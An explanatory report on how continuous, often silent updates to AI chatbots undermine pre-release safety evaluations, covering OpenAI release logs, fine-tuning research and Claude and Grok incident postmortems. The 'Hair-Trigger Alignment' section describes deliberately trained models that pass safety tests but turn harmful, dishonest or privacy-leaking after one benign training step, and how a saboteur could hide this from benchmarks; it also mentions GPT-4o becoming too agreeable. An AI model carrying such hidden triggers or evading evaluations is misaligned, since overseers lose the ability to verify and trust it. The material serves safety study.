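# Continuous deployment and live A/B testing of AI model updates as a safety problem

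## How AI services change after release

Continuous deployment means changing a software service in small, frequent steps while people are using it. Companies that run AI chatbots work this way. OpenAI, for example, retrains the models behind ChatGPT, rewrites their standing instructions and adjusts how long they reason before answering, often without changing the product name. These companies also test their models for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour before release, and publish many of the results. Such pre-deployment evaluations cover only the version tested, so the published results may no longer hold after a later change.

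The practice of updating AI services continuously comes from the web. A company that sold software on disks had to collect its changes into an edition, test it for months and live with its faults until the next one. A website runs on its owner's machines, so the owner can replace the code at any time, and visitors get the new version with their next click. In 2009 two engineers from the photo-sharing site Flickr told a conference that their company deployed new code more than ten times a day. Frequent deployment makes sense for ordinary code because small changes are easier to understand than big ones, and when one breaks something, engineers know where to look and can restore the old code in minutes.

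The method suits language models less well. A programmer who edits a payment page can mostly tell from the code which other pages depend on it. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no one can yet tell from those numbers everything that a further adjustment will affect.

### One message through the system

When a ChatGPT user asks whether a medicine is safe to take with alcohol, software first picks the model that will answer. At the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) described it as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI can change the routing rules without changing either model. According to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), OpenAI stopped automatically sending free users' harder questions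 to the reasoning model in December 2025, and in September 2026 it ended automatic switching for the paid Plus and Pro plans too, except for safety purposes. Users who reach their message limit get a smaller fallback model that does not appear in the menu. OpenAI replaced that model in April 2026 and again in July.

The chosen model receives more text than the user typed. The provider places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's question, and ChatGPT may add details from the user's earlier chats. The provider can edit the system prompt without training the model again. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) include a January 2026 edit that gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational personality and a May 2025 edit meant to make GPT-4o call the image generator when a user wanted a picture.

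The model computes an answer from all this text using its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Engineers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. A company can train the model further and deploy the new checkpoint under the old name. Separately, it can change how much the model reasons before replying. OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026 and again in February, and in January it also reduced a second setting by mistake.

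The model may call tools such as web search while it answers, and other programs check the conversation for problems. Since January 2026, a separate model has used account and usage signals to estimate which ChatGPT accounts probably belong to minors, so that teen safeguards apply to them. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI introduced in September 2026, came with monitoring that can pause or stop a conversation if the model seems to have misread the user's instructions. When a company adjusts one of these checks, users can get different answers even though the model's weights are the same.

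*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) divides a deployed AI system into three layers. The model layer contains the weights, and the system layer around it contains prompts, classifiers, routing, tools and reasoning budgets. The surface layer covers differences between the chatbot and the API, the interface through which programmers use the same models. The paper observes that governance frameworks focus mainly on the model layer, while many of the changes happen in the other two.

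### Names, tests and releases

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a different snapshot at any time. In March 2025, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-4o behind the API name "chatgpt-4o-latest" and promised that a dated version would follow some weeks later. Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT's default Instant model with better accuracy and personalization* reported that GPT-5.5 Instant reached programmers under a similar name, "chat-latest". Other companies also use aliases. Abraham and Bucknall cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose "deepseek-chat" has been available continuously since May 2024 while the model behind it has gone through several versions. Programmers who want stable behaviour can request a snapshot if the provider offers one, but chatbot users mostly choose from a menu of product names.

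A silent update is a change that materially affects behaviour and that the provider does not disclose with a version and a date. A new routing rule can therefore be a silent update, while a complete retraining is not one if the provider discloses it this way. Providers may also disclose an update but give little detail about it. In August 2024 OpenAI announced a new version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, but said it could not yet specify exactly how the responses differed.

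OpenAI knew about the preference from what it called "experiment results and qualitative feedback". The standard experiment for this purpose is the A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions and compares results such as how often they rate an answer well or whether they come back the next day. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the company can attribute a difference in results to the version. The company may also choose guardrail metrics, which are measures that must not get worse for the tested version to ship. Unlike a pre-deployment evaluation, an A/B test measures the new version while people are already using it.

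In a staged rollout, the company releases a version to a growing share of users and checks the results at each step. Engineers call the first small step a canary. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations some days before its paying subscribers. 9to5Mac linked the slow start to the model's hacking abilities, which had reached the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's own scheme for grading dangerous capabilities. A company may also release a version gradually because its computers can't yet serve all its users, which is not a staged rollout in this sense.

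A rollback returns users to the earlier version. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its o4-mini model after its automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. The company had deployed the snapshot less than a week earlier to improve the length of responses. It had also reverted an update to GPT-4o that April because the model had become too agreeable.

### The record for 2026

OpenAI keeps two public logs, one for its models and one for ChatGPT as a whole. The table combines their entries from January to May 2026. The last column shows which part of the system OpenAI said it was changing.

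| Date (2026) | Change in ChatGPT | Part of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | More conversational default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant | System prompt |
| 4 February | Correction to the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking | Reasoning setting |
| 10 February | More measured tone for GPT-5.2 Instant | Not stated |
| 13 February | Retirement of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and GPT-5 | Choice of models |
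| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant takes over from GPT-5.2 Instant | New model |
| 5 March | Release of GPT-5.4 Thinking | New model |
| 11 March | Retirement of GPT-5.1; open conversations continue on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4 | Choice of models |
| 16 March | Fewer teaser phrases from GPT-5.3 Instant | Not stated |
| 18 March | GPT-5.4 mini becomes a fallback for paying users | New model and routing |
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant becomes the default for everyone | New model |
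| 28 May | More readable answers from GPT-5.5 Instant; removal of its "canvas" editor | Not stated for the style change |

In three of these cases, OpenAI changed the default model's behaviour and kept its name without saying whether it had changed the weights or the prompt. Model retirements matter too, because a user can return to an old conversation and find a different model continuing it.

OpenAI kept changing its models at this pace for the rest of the year. It retired GPT-5.2 on 12 June and altered GPT-5.5 Instant, by then its most-used model in ChatGPT, on 24 June. It released GPT-5.6 Sol to paying users on 9 July. On 6 August it revised Sol under the same name and began moving free users to a sister model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) noted that the revised Sol was only for ordinary chats. For a time, "GPT-5.6 Sol"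 therefore referred to different versions in the chat window and in OpenAI's tools for longer tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 to paying users on 7 October and to everyone else a day later.

Part of the record for the last weeks of the year comes from a copy of OpenAI's model log in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on 14 October. On 29 October it made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for free users but did not change the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans. GPT-6.2 reached the API in mid-November, and on 23 November OpenAI set 23 December as the target date for retiring GPT-5.6 Sol from the chat window. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), a partly Filipino edition of its release notes, gives 11 December as the end date for two older voice modes.

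OpenAI announced ten changes to the default model in the free version of ChatGPT in the forty weeks from 22 January to 29 October. Four introduced a new model, and six altered the current one without changing its name. The true number of changes is probably higher, because this count excludes unannounced changes and changes to the systems around the model, such as memory, search and filters.

Neither log is complete. The model log is missing the new defaults from May, August and October, as well as the June change to GPT-5.5 Instant. As of 30 October, the ChatGPT log was missing the 29 October change that made GPT-6 less flattering.

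OpenAI mentioned no safety evaluation in the model log's thirteen entries on model changes from January to May 2026, or in the entries on later model changes in either log. It did include other test results in these notes. In June 2026, it reported that a new dictation model made at least 10 per cent fewer word errors than its predecessor in the top languages tested.

The count is weak evidence of how much testing OpenAI did, because the company usually publishes safety results in a separate document, the system card. Its July 2026 log entry for a new voice model contained nothing about safety tests, but OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) has the same date as the entry. Similarly, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* reports new baseline safety figures for a version whose protections were largely the same as GPT-5's. The more worrying entries are for models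 that changed but kept the same name, such as those of 10 February and 16 March, where OpenAI didn't refer readers to any safety document.

### What the old evaluation still supports

Suppose a company tests version A and finds that it refuses nearly every request for help with a weapon. This result supports a claim about version A, but users then get version B. To make the same claim about B, someone has to repeat the test on B or give a good reason to think that the differences between the versions don't affect responses to such requests. "Version" here means the whole deployed system, so GPT-5.2 Instant before 22 January and GPT-5.2 Instant after it are two versions, even if every weight stayed the same.

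OpenAI has used both methods. When it released GPT-4.1 mini in ChatGPT in May 2025, it wrote that the model had been through standard safety evaluations. A month later it released o3-pro, a version of o3 that reasons for longer, and referred readers to the o3 system card because the underlying model was the same. This argument for reusing the earlier safety claims addresses the weights, but not whether longer reasoning changes what the system can do or will agree to do.

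Small changes between versions also add up. If a company compares each version only with the one before, and its tests cannot detect a loss of less than one percentage point, then ten updates could lower a safety score by nearly ten points without any comparison detecting a loss. Someone can detect drift, a measured change in behaviour between two dates or versions, only by keeping the old results and comparing new ones with them.

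Outsiders first have to find out which version they are using. System cards and company safety policies assume what Abraham and Bucknall call a "chain of custody" from the evaluated model to the served one. They found that no provider in their sample published enough for outsiders to check it.

### Why not leave a tested model alone?

Freezing a system after its evaluation would avoid the whole problem, but it would also leave unfixed any faults the evaluation may have found and those that users will find later. Some updates make answers more accurate. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* describes an internal test on financial, medical and legal prompts in which responses with at least one factual error were 68 per cent less common with the revised Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. For the person asking about medicine and alcohol, that is a safety improvement if it holds outside the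 company's own test. Other updates add protections that users barely notice. In 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" as part of an effort to help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm or violence that only become clear over time. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference for responses with or without them.

The clearest case is the GPT-5 update of October 2025, which concerned users in mental distress. The work began with routing. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025), published on 2 September, announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. By the end of the month, OpenAI was testing this routing on live conversations, one message at a time. After strong reactions from users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the test in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) and said that ChatGPT would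 tell users which model was active if they asked.

On 3 October OpenAI began rolling out a retrained version of GPT-5 Instant, its fast model. The company had trained it to detect signs of distress, calm the conversation and direct people to crisis services where appropriate. Because the fast model now handled such conversations as well as the reasoning model did, OpenAI also began routing them to GPT-5 Instant for quicker replies. The model kept the same name even though the update changed both its weights and the routing.

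OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update to GPT-5, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, reduced responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65 to 80 per cent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of responses that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27 to 92 per cent for prompts related to psychosis, from 77 to 91 per cent for suicide and from 50 to 97 per cent for emotional dependency. OpenAI ran these tests against its own rules, and it cautioned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Even so, freezing GPT-5 in August to keep its evaluation valid would have left the psychosis score at 27 per cent.

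OpenAI published the comparison behind these figures on 27 October, 24 days after the new version began to reach users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) names the two versions gpt-5-aug-15 and gpt-5-oct-3, so readers can at least tell which results belong to which. It also reports a small regression, a decline in performance after an update. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the October version was slightly less accurate than the August one and made up slightly more answers. Most people would accept that decline in return for the gains on suicide and psychosis. OpenAI found it because it had tested the new version on more than the behaviour it set out to fix.

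## Why safety results may not survive a change to the weights

Training GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress could also affect its factual accuracy because a language model doesn't keep each skill in a separate set of weights. In each training step, software measures the model's error on a batch of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce it. A weight that helps the model write a comforting reply may also help it recall a date or refuse a request for a bomb recipe. The adjustment doesn't take those other uses into account unless the batch includes examples of them.

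Models learn to refuse dangerous requests through training, so later training can weaken that behaviour. Much of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a relatively small set of examples. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work on how models represent refusal. Arditi and colleagues (2024) traced refusal to specific directions, or patterns, in a model's internal activity. Bach and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning shifts a model's safety structures rather than erasing them.

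### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Training a chat model on harmless data can weaken its safety, which was a surprising result in 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama. Training on Dolly, another harmless collection, had a similar effect.

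Qi and colleagues suggested that the models may have forgotten some of their safety training, or that practice at being helpful may have worked against the habit of refusing, but they did not determine which was right. They also tried mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell to 19.7 per cent with 500 of these examples and was 22.1 per cent with 1,000, still about four times the original figure.

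Results for newer models are less uniform. Hawkins and colleagues wrote 1,000 harmless questions and answers with the help of an AI model and translated them into eight other languages. They used this data to fine-tune six small models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, then counted how often each of 357 versions complied with 440 harmful requests. After fine-tuning, the smallest Gemma model in many cases complied twice as often as before. The smallest Qwen model usually complied less often, perhaps because the training had damaged its abilities more generally.

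The larger Gemma model hardly changed after training in English. After training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as the original. But the versions trained in other languages generally complied less often than the original when tested in English. A company that retested only in English could have concluded that a model had become safer when it had become less safe.

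Fine-tuning can also damage safe behaviour other than refusal. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, on conversations with an office assistant, then tested whether the models could judge when it is appropriate to share personal information. In one version of the data, the assistant asked permission before looking through emails and files. In the other, it used whatever seemed relevant without asking, as an assistant in that role might reasonably do. On 493 unrelated privacy scenarios, models trained on the second version lost 70.2 per cent of their original accuracy on average, while those trained on the first lost less than 1.5 per cent.

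GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini also lost between 20 and 25 per cent of their accuracy on the privacy scenarios after training on a collection of real empathetic conversations. Their scores on a standard test of harmful requests to AI agents changed by no more than 2 per cent, so the test would not have revealed this loss.

Goel and colleagues found almost no loss of privacy judgement after training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K substantially weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than training on openly harmful data did. Whether a dataset is harmless therefore depends on the model and the behaviour being tested.

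It is hard to protect a model's safety by inspecting the training data, because harmless examples can also weaken it. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes work by He and colleagues, who weakened safety by training on harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal calculations. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models only on answers that were right in their own setting, such as advice to choose animals by sex for breeding. When the researchers then asked about people, for example in the workplace, the share of misaligned answers rose from at most 3.4 per cent to between 29 and 51 per cent across four Llama and Qwen models.

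The original models already represented the two kinds of question in similar ways internally, and training on one also shifted the other. Scores on broad alignment tests barely changed. In a parallel experiment on privacy, Bakman and colleagues mixed as many as 4,000 general safety examples into 1,000 training examples and found no reliable protection. Examples from the affected subject did work, but a company can add them only if it has guessed which subject the update will affect.

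All these experiments are closer to a customer adapting a model than to OpenAI retraining GPT-5. Most used small models, and none included the large amount of safety training that a provider can add to an update. They show that an update can damage behaviour its makers weren't thinking about, but not how often this happens in the updates companies ship.

### Hair-trigger alignment

In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove that no amount of black-box evaluation can establish that a model will stay safe after its next update. In black-box evaluation, testers send inputs to a model and judge the outputs without examining its weights.

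The proof starts with a list of forbidden pairs, each a question and an answer that the model must not give to it. A model is aligned in the static sense if it gives none of the forbidden answers. It is robust to a batch of training data if it still gives none of them after one training step of any size on that batch. The theorem is that static alignment does not imply robustness, and that no black-box evaluation can certify robustness, even with unlimited questions.

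Safety results may not survive a change to the weights because two networks can give identical answers and still respond differently to training. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn gives 6 for an input of 1 if its weights are 2 and 3. A second network with weights of 0.2 and 30 gives the same answer for this and every other input. Each network is then trained for one step, with a step size of 0.01, on an example where the input is 1 and the correct answer is 5. The change to each weight is proportional to the other weight. The first network's weights move to 1.97 and 2.98, and its answer becomes 5.87, slightly closer to 5. The second network's weights move to −0.1 and 29.998, and its answer becomes roughly −3.

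Bakman and colleagues do the same with matrices. They multiply one layer of a network by an invertible matrix and the next layer by its inverse. The two cancel out, so every answer stays the same, but the matrix changes what a training step does. They can choose the matrix so that one step on a given batch makes the network produce a forbidden answer of their choice. The number of such answers they can plant can grow in proportion to the layer's width.

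The proof makes several simplifying assumptions. It updates only the last two linear layers of a simple network. It measures error by squared differences, although the researchers say the argument extends to other measures. It also excludes some special cases, such as a batch on which the model already makes no error.

The theorem's most important condition is that whoever builds the dangerous network knows the update batch and step size in advance. For nearly any batch, some network passes every test and then fails after training on that batch, but the theorem doesn't show that any one network would fail after every possible update.

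#### Building the fragile models

To find out whether real language models can behave this way, Bakman and colleagues deliberately trained fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. The training goal had two parts:

L(θ; safe examples) + L(θ − η∇L(θ; harmless batch); harmful examples)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the error, η for the step size, and ∇L for the gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest. The first part trains the current model to answer safely. The second part calculates the weights that would result from one step on a harmless batch of 32 Alpaca examples, and trains the model with those weights to answer harmfully. The researchers reduced both errors together and obtained a model that behaves well until someone updates it.

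They then took one real training step and tested the models on AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions that they had not used in training. The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

| Data for the single step | Ordinary Llama | Fragile Llama | Ordinary Mistral | Fragile Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the update) | 97.5 | 95.4 | 85.2 | 94.8 |
| The same 32 Alpaca examples | 97.3 | 8.5 | 80.9 | 4.4 |
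| Other Alpaca examples | 97.3 | 9.4 | 85.1 | 23.2 |
| Dolly | 98.7 | 22.3 | 78.8 | 8.0 |
| GSM8K maths problems | 97.5 | 92.3 | 78.6 | 85.3 |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the ordinary one. The researchers built similar models for two other behaviours. They trained a fragile Llama to lie after the update, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 54.9 per cent to 6.2 per cent. Another model recovered private information that it had appeared to forget.

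The fragility carried over to other general instructions but mostly not to maths problems. When the researchers cut the step size to a tenth, they could no longer produce models that passed the tests and then failed. Ordinary Llama's scores barely changed in any of the conditions. Ordinary Mistral lost up to 6.6 points after one step, which may be partly chance with 500 prompts and is much less than the fragile versions lost.

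The language-model experiment in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* used a single model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama, and varied only the number of extra trainable weights. The number of random sequences the model could conceal until the update grew roughly in proportion to the number of trainable weights. This fits the theorem, but the experiment didn't compare small chat models with large ones, so the evidence is narrower than the claim in the paper's ICML page summary that larger models can hide more of this behaviour.

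#### How much the result matters in practice

Bakman and colleagues leave open whether models that turn harmful after one more training step ever arise by accident. They deliberately trained their models to do this, and ordinary training objectives have no term that favours harmful behaviour after the next step. The more direct danger is sabotage by someone with access to the training process. Gloaguen and colleagues have also built models that turn harmful after seemingly harmless fine-tuning, and they treat the method as an attack.

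The fragile language models, unlike the networks in the proof, do not answer exactly as the originals do, so a large enough test might expose them. The researchers argue that a saboteur could prevent this by adding the test questions to the safe examples during training. That works against a published benchmark, but not against questions that the testers keep secret.

For a company with no saboteur, the theorem limits only what tests before an update can establish about the model after it. The company can still test the updated model to learn how it currently behaves.

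### Four model families over three generations

Drift between real releases is easier to measure, at least where developers publish the weights. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) audited three successive generations of four model families: Yi and Qwen from China, Mistral from France, and Google's Gemma. They gave all 12 models the same 200 questions from each of five tests, which cover truthfulness, social bias, toxic language and the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. They asked every question in three formats and averaged the results.

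Scores on 200 questions vary by chance, so the researchers estimated how much movement chance alone would produce. They pooled each family's results over the three generations, assumed that all three had the same underlying success rate, and simulated the audit 5,000 times. In the simulations, scores moved by an average of 2.22 percentage points between one generation and the next. The real scores moved by an average of 8.00 points, 3.6 times as much. The average was still 7.68 points when the researchers counted only the steps in which the model stayed the same size.

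New generations were not reliably better, and scores fell in 19 of the 40 comparisons (47.5 per cent). Qwen's truthfulness score rose from 42.5 to 51.3 per cent and then dropped to 24.7, while Mistral's stayed within about a point over all three generations. Yi improved by 23 points at separating safe from unsafe requests. Looking at only one model family would have given a misleading idea of how stable such scores are.

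The audit supports only the narrow claim that a score for one generation of these model families poorly predicts the score for the next. Fan and colleagues tested models with at most 12 billion parameters and ran them in a compressed form. Four of the five tests were non-standard versions, and two of those four used labels derived by simple rules. They did not keep the answers to individual questions, so they could not check how much the results depended on which 200 questions they had chosen. They therefore call the comparison with the no-drift reference descriptive, not a significance test.

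A new generation is also a much bigger change than most updates to a chatbot. Its developers may have changed the original training data, the later instruction training and how the model splits up text. The audit is therefore more relevant to OpenAI's replacement of GPT-5.2 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant than to a small adjustment under an unchanged name, which might cause far less drift.

### Certifying an update in advance

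The hair-trigger theorem rules out guarantees based on a model's answers alone, but a company can also examine its own weights. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a region of weight settings and certify that every setting in it keeps the model's average performance on a chosen task above a chosen minimum. Any update that stays in that region keeps the guarantee, whatever data or training method produced it.

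In practice the region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. To check a box, the researchers feed test examples through the network and calculate the limits layer by layer to get a range for every output. They then assume the worst case, in which the correct answer gets the lowest score in its range and every other answer gets the highest score in its own. If accuracy is still good enough, the whole box is safe.

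They enlarge the box step by step and impose a penalty when the worst case falls below the minimum. Enforcing the limits is then simple. If a weight must stay between 0.4 and 0.7 and an update would set it to 0.9, the software sets it to 0.7.

The researchers also add a safety margin because the test examples are only a sample. For a measure between 0 and 1, the margin is √(ln(1/β)/(2N)), where N is the number of examples and β is the accepted chance of error. With 1,000 examples and a 5 per cent chance of error, accuracy on the sample must exceed the required minimum by about 3.9 percentage points.

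The method is slower than ordinary training, taking about 43 seconds instead of 16 on two tasks in recognising handwritten digits. Finding the box took about 13 of those 43 seconds. The restriction on learning can be a bigger drawback. In one digit experiment, a model confined to the basic box reached only 20 per cent accuracy on its second task. Its accuracy rose to 73 per cent when the researchers used some data from that task to decide which weights most needed room to change. A company could do the same only if it knew roughly what its next update was for.

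A guarantee that doesn't depend on the training method might be useful for systems that improve themselves. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn that when such a system changes how it updates itself, earlier verification may no longer hold. A box around the weights would still apply after that change, but it would not restrict changes to prompts, memories or tools, which these systems also make.

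So far, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues have shown the method on small trainable parts. For images, they certified a network with two small convolutional layers and a final classification layer and, in a separate test, the classifier on top of ResNet18, a standard image model. For language, they certified a single linear layer that sorted text representations into categories such as hateful and not hateful. The representations came from commercial models, including OpenAI's and Google's, which they left frozen.

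The researchers argue that the method could in principle work with a model of any size. But the calculated ranges get wider with every layer, so in a deep network the worst case soon looks unacceptable unless the early layers barely change. The method would also need a measure of "refuses dangerous requests" that software can calculate for every weight setting in the box. The certificate would cover only the behaviour captured by that measure, so a model with guaranteed refusals could still get worse at judging privacy questions.

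## Failures caused by prompts, settings and routing

A guarantee about a model's weights doesn't cover changes to anything else. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI all released changes to prompts, settings or serving software that made their chatbots worse while the weights stayed the same. xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers questions publicly on Musk's social network, X. The table shows how long each change affected users, mostly based on the companies' own dates.

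| System | Change | Period | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Unapproved edit to the prompt | 14 May 2025 | A few hours |
| Grok | Code update that added old instructions | 7 to 8 July 2025 | 16 hours |
| Claude | Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 30 days |
| Claude | Wrong setting on Google's chips | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | 8 days |
| Claude | Faulty software for choosing the next word | 26 August to 12 September 2025 | 17 days |
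| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Accidental cut in Extended thinking time | 10 January to 4 February 2026 | 25 days |
| Claude Code | Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | 34 days |
| Claude Code | Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude Code | Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April 2026 | 4 days |

### Three bugs in Claude at once

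In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began to report worse answers. The company eventually found three bugs in the software that runs its models, according to an unofficial copy of its account of the incident, McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

The longest-lasting bug was in the routing. Anthropic had set up some servers for a coming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens (pieces of words) at once. From 5 August, its software mistakenly sent about 0.8 per cent of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to those servers. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across machines, and the misrouted share grew, reaching 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix by 18 September.

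About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong server. This figure is higher than 16 per cent because it counts people rather than messages, and each person sends many. If every message had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 messages would have about a 30 per cent chance of at least one error, since 1 − 0.992⁴⁵ is about 0.30.

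The messages were not independent, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages probably went there too. Counting conversations is therefore more realistic than counting messages. At the peak rate of 16 per cent, two new conversations had a 29 per cent chance of at least one going to the wrong server. This "sticky" routing also concentrated the damage, so one programmer could get poor answers throughout a long conversation while a colleague noticed nothing.

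The misrouting rarely affected customers who used Claude through other companies' cloud services. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's Vertex AI. Someone who tested Sonnet 4 on either service would have learned almost nothing about the problem in Claude Code.

The other two bugs affected the selection of words in Claude's answers. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and separate software picks one of the likelier ones. On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some of the Google chips that run Claude, and as a result, tokens that should almost never appear sometimes got a high probability. Users saw Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or syntax errors in code.

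The remaining bug could remove the most likely token from the candidates. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as most likely. Anthropic had worked around one form of this problem in December 2024. On 26 August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which other operations ran nearby and whether debugging tools were on.

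Users found these problems before Anthropic's tests did. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, Anthropic thanks them for detailed reports that helped to isolate the bugs. The company admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). One reason it gave was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The problem was also hard to detect because the initial misrouting rate was only 0.8 per cent. Even if every misrouted request had produced a wrong answer, an average test score would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

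Privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different machines, which made the reports look contradictory. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's routine change in load balancing.

### How Claude Code lost its train of thought

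Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Code in the spring of 2026. Claude Code reads and edits a programmer's files over many steps, and its behaviour depends heavily on the software around the model. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced about six weeks of complaints to three changes in that software. The same models, including Opus 4.6, still worked normally through the API, so testing them there would not have revealed the problem.

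On 4 March, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and a message inside the program told users about the change. Users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company went back to high effort on 7 April. It had known about the loss from its tests but misjudged how much users would mind.

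The caching bug was an accident. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history so that the model can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic also stores a processed copy of recent conversations, called a cache, to make the next request cheaper. If the user pauses for long enough, Anthropic discards the copy and has to process the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user who pauses a 900,000-token conversation for an hour could use a significant part of their usage allowance on the next message.

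Anthropic therefore decided to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but the new code deleted it again at every later turn. For the rest of the session, the model in Claude Code kept only its most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, it could lose even the reasoning from the current turn. The model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw repetition, forgetfulness and odd choices of tools. The repeated deletions also made the stored copies useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

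The faulty code passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only conversations that had been idle for an hour, which a short test would not include. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One was a server-side test of message queuing that ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff could miss it even when they tested the version meant for the public. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

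When a company runs many experiments at once, employees can miss a bug that appears only in some combinations of settings, even when they are looking for it. Ten independent experiments with two settings each create 1,024 possible versions of a product, and an employee's computer runs only one of them at a time.

Anthropic introduced the word limits with the release of Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The new model tended to write at length, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that allowed at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in the final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the limits in place, and Anthropic removed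 them on 20 April. InfoQ described this as a 3 per cent fall in quality, but Anthropic reported the drop for one evaluation and did not say what that evaluation measured.

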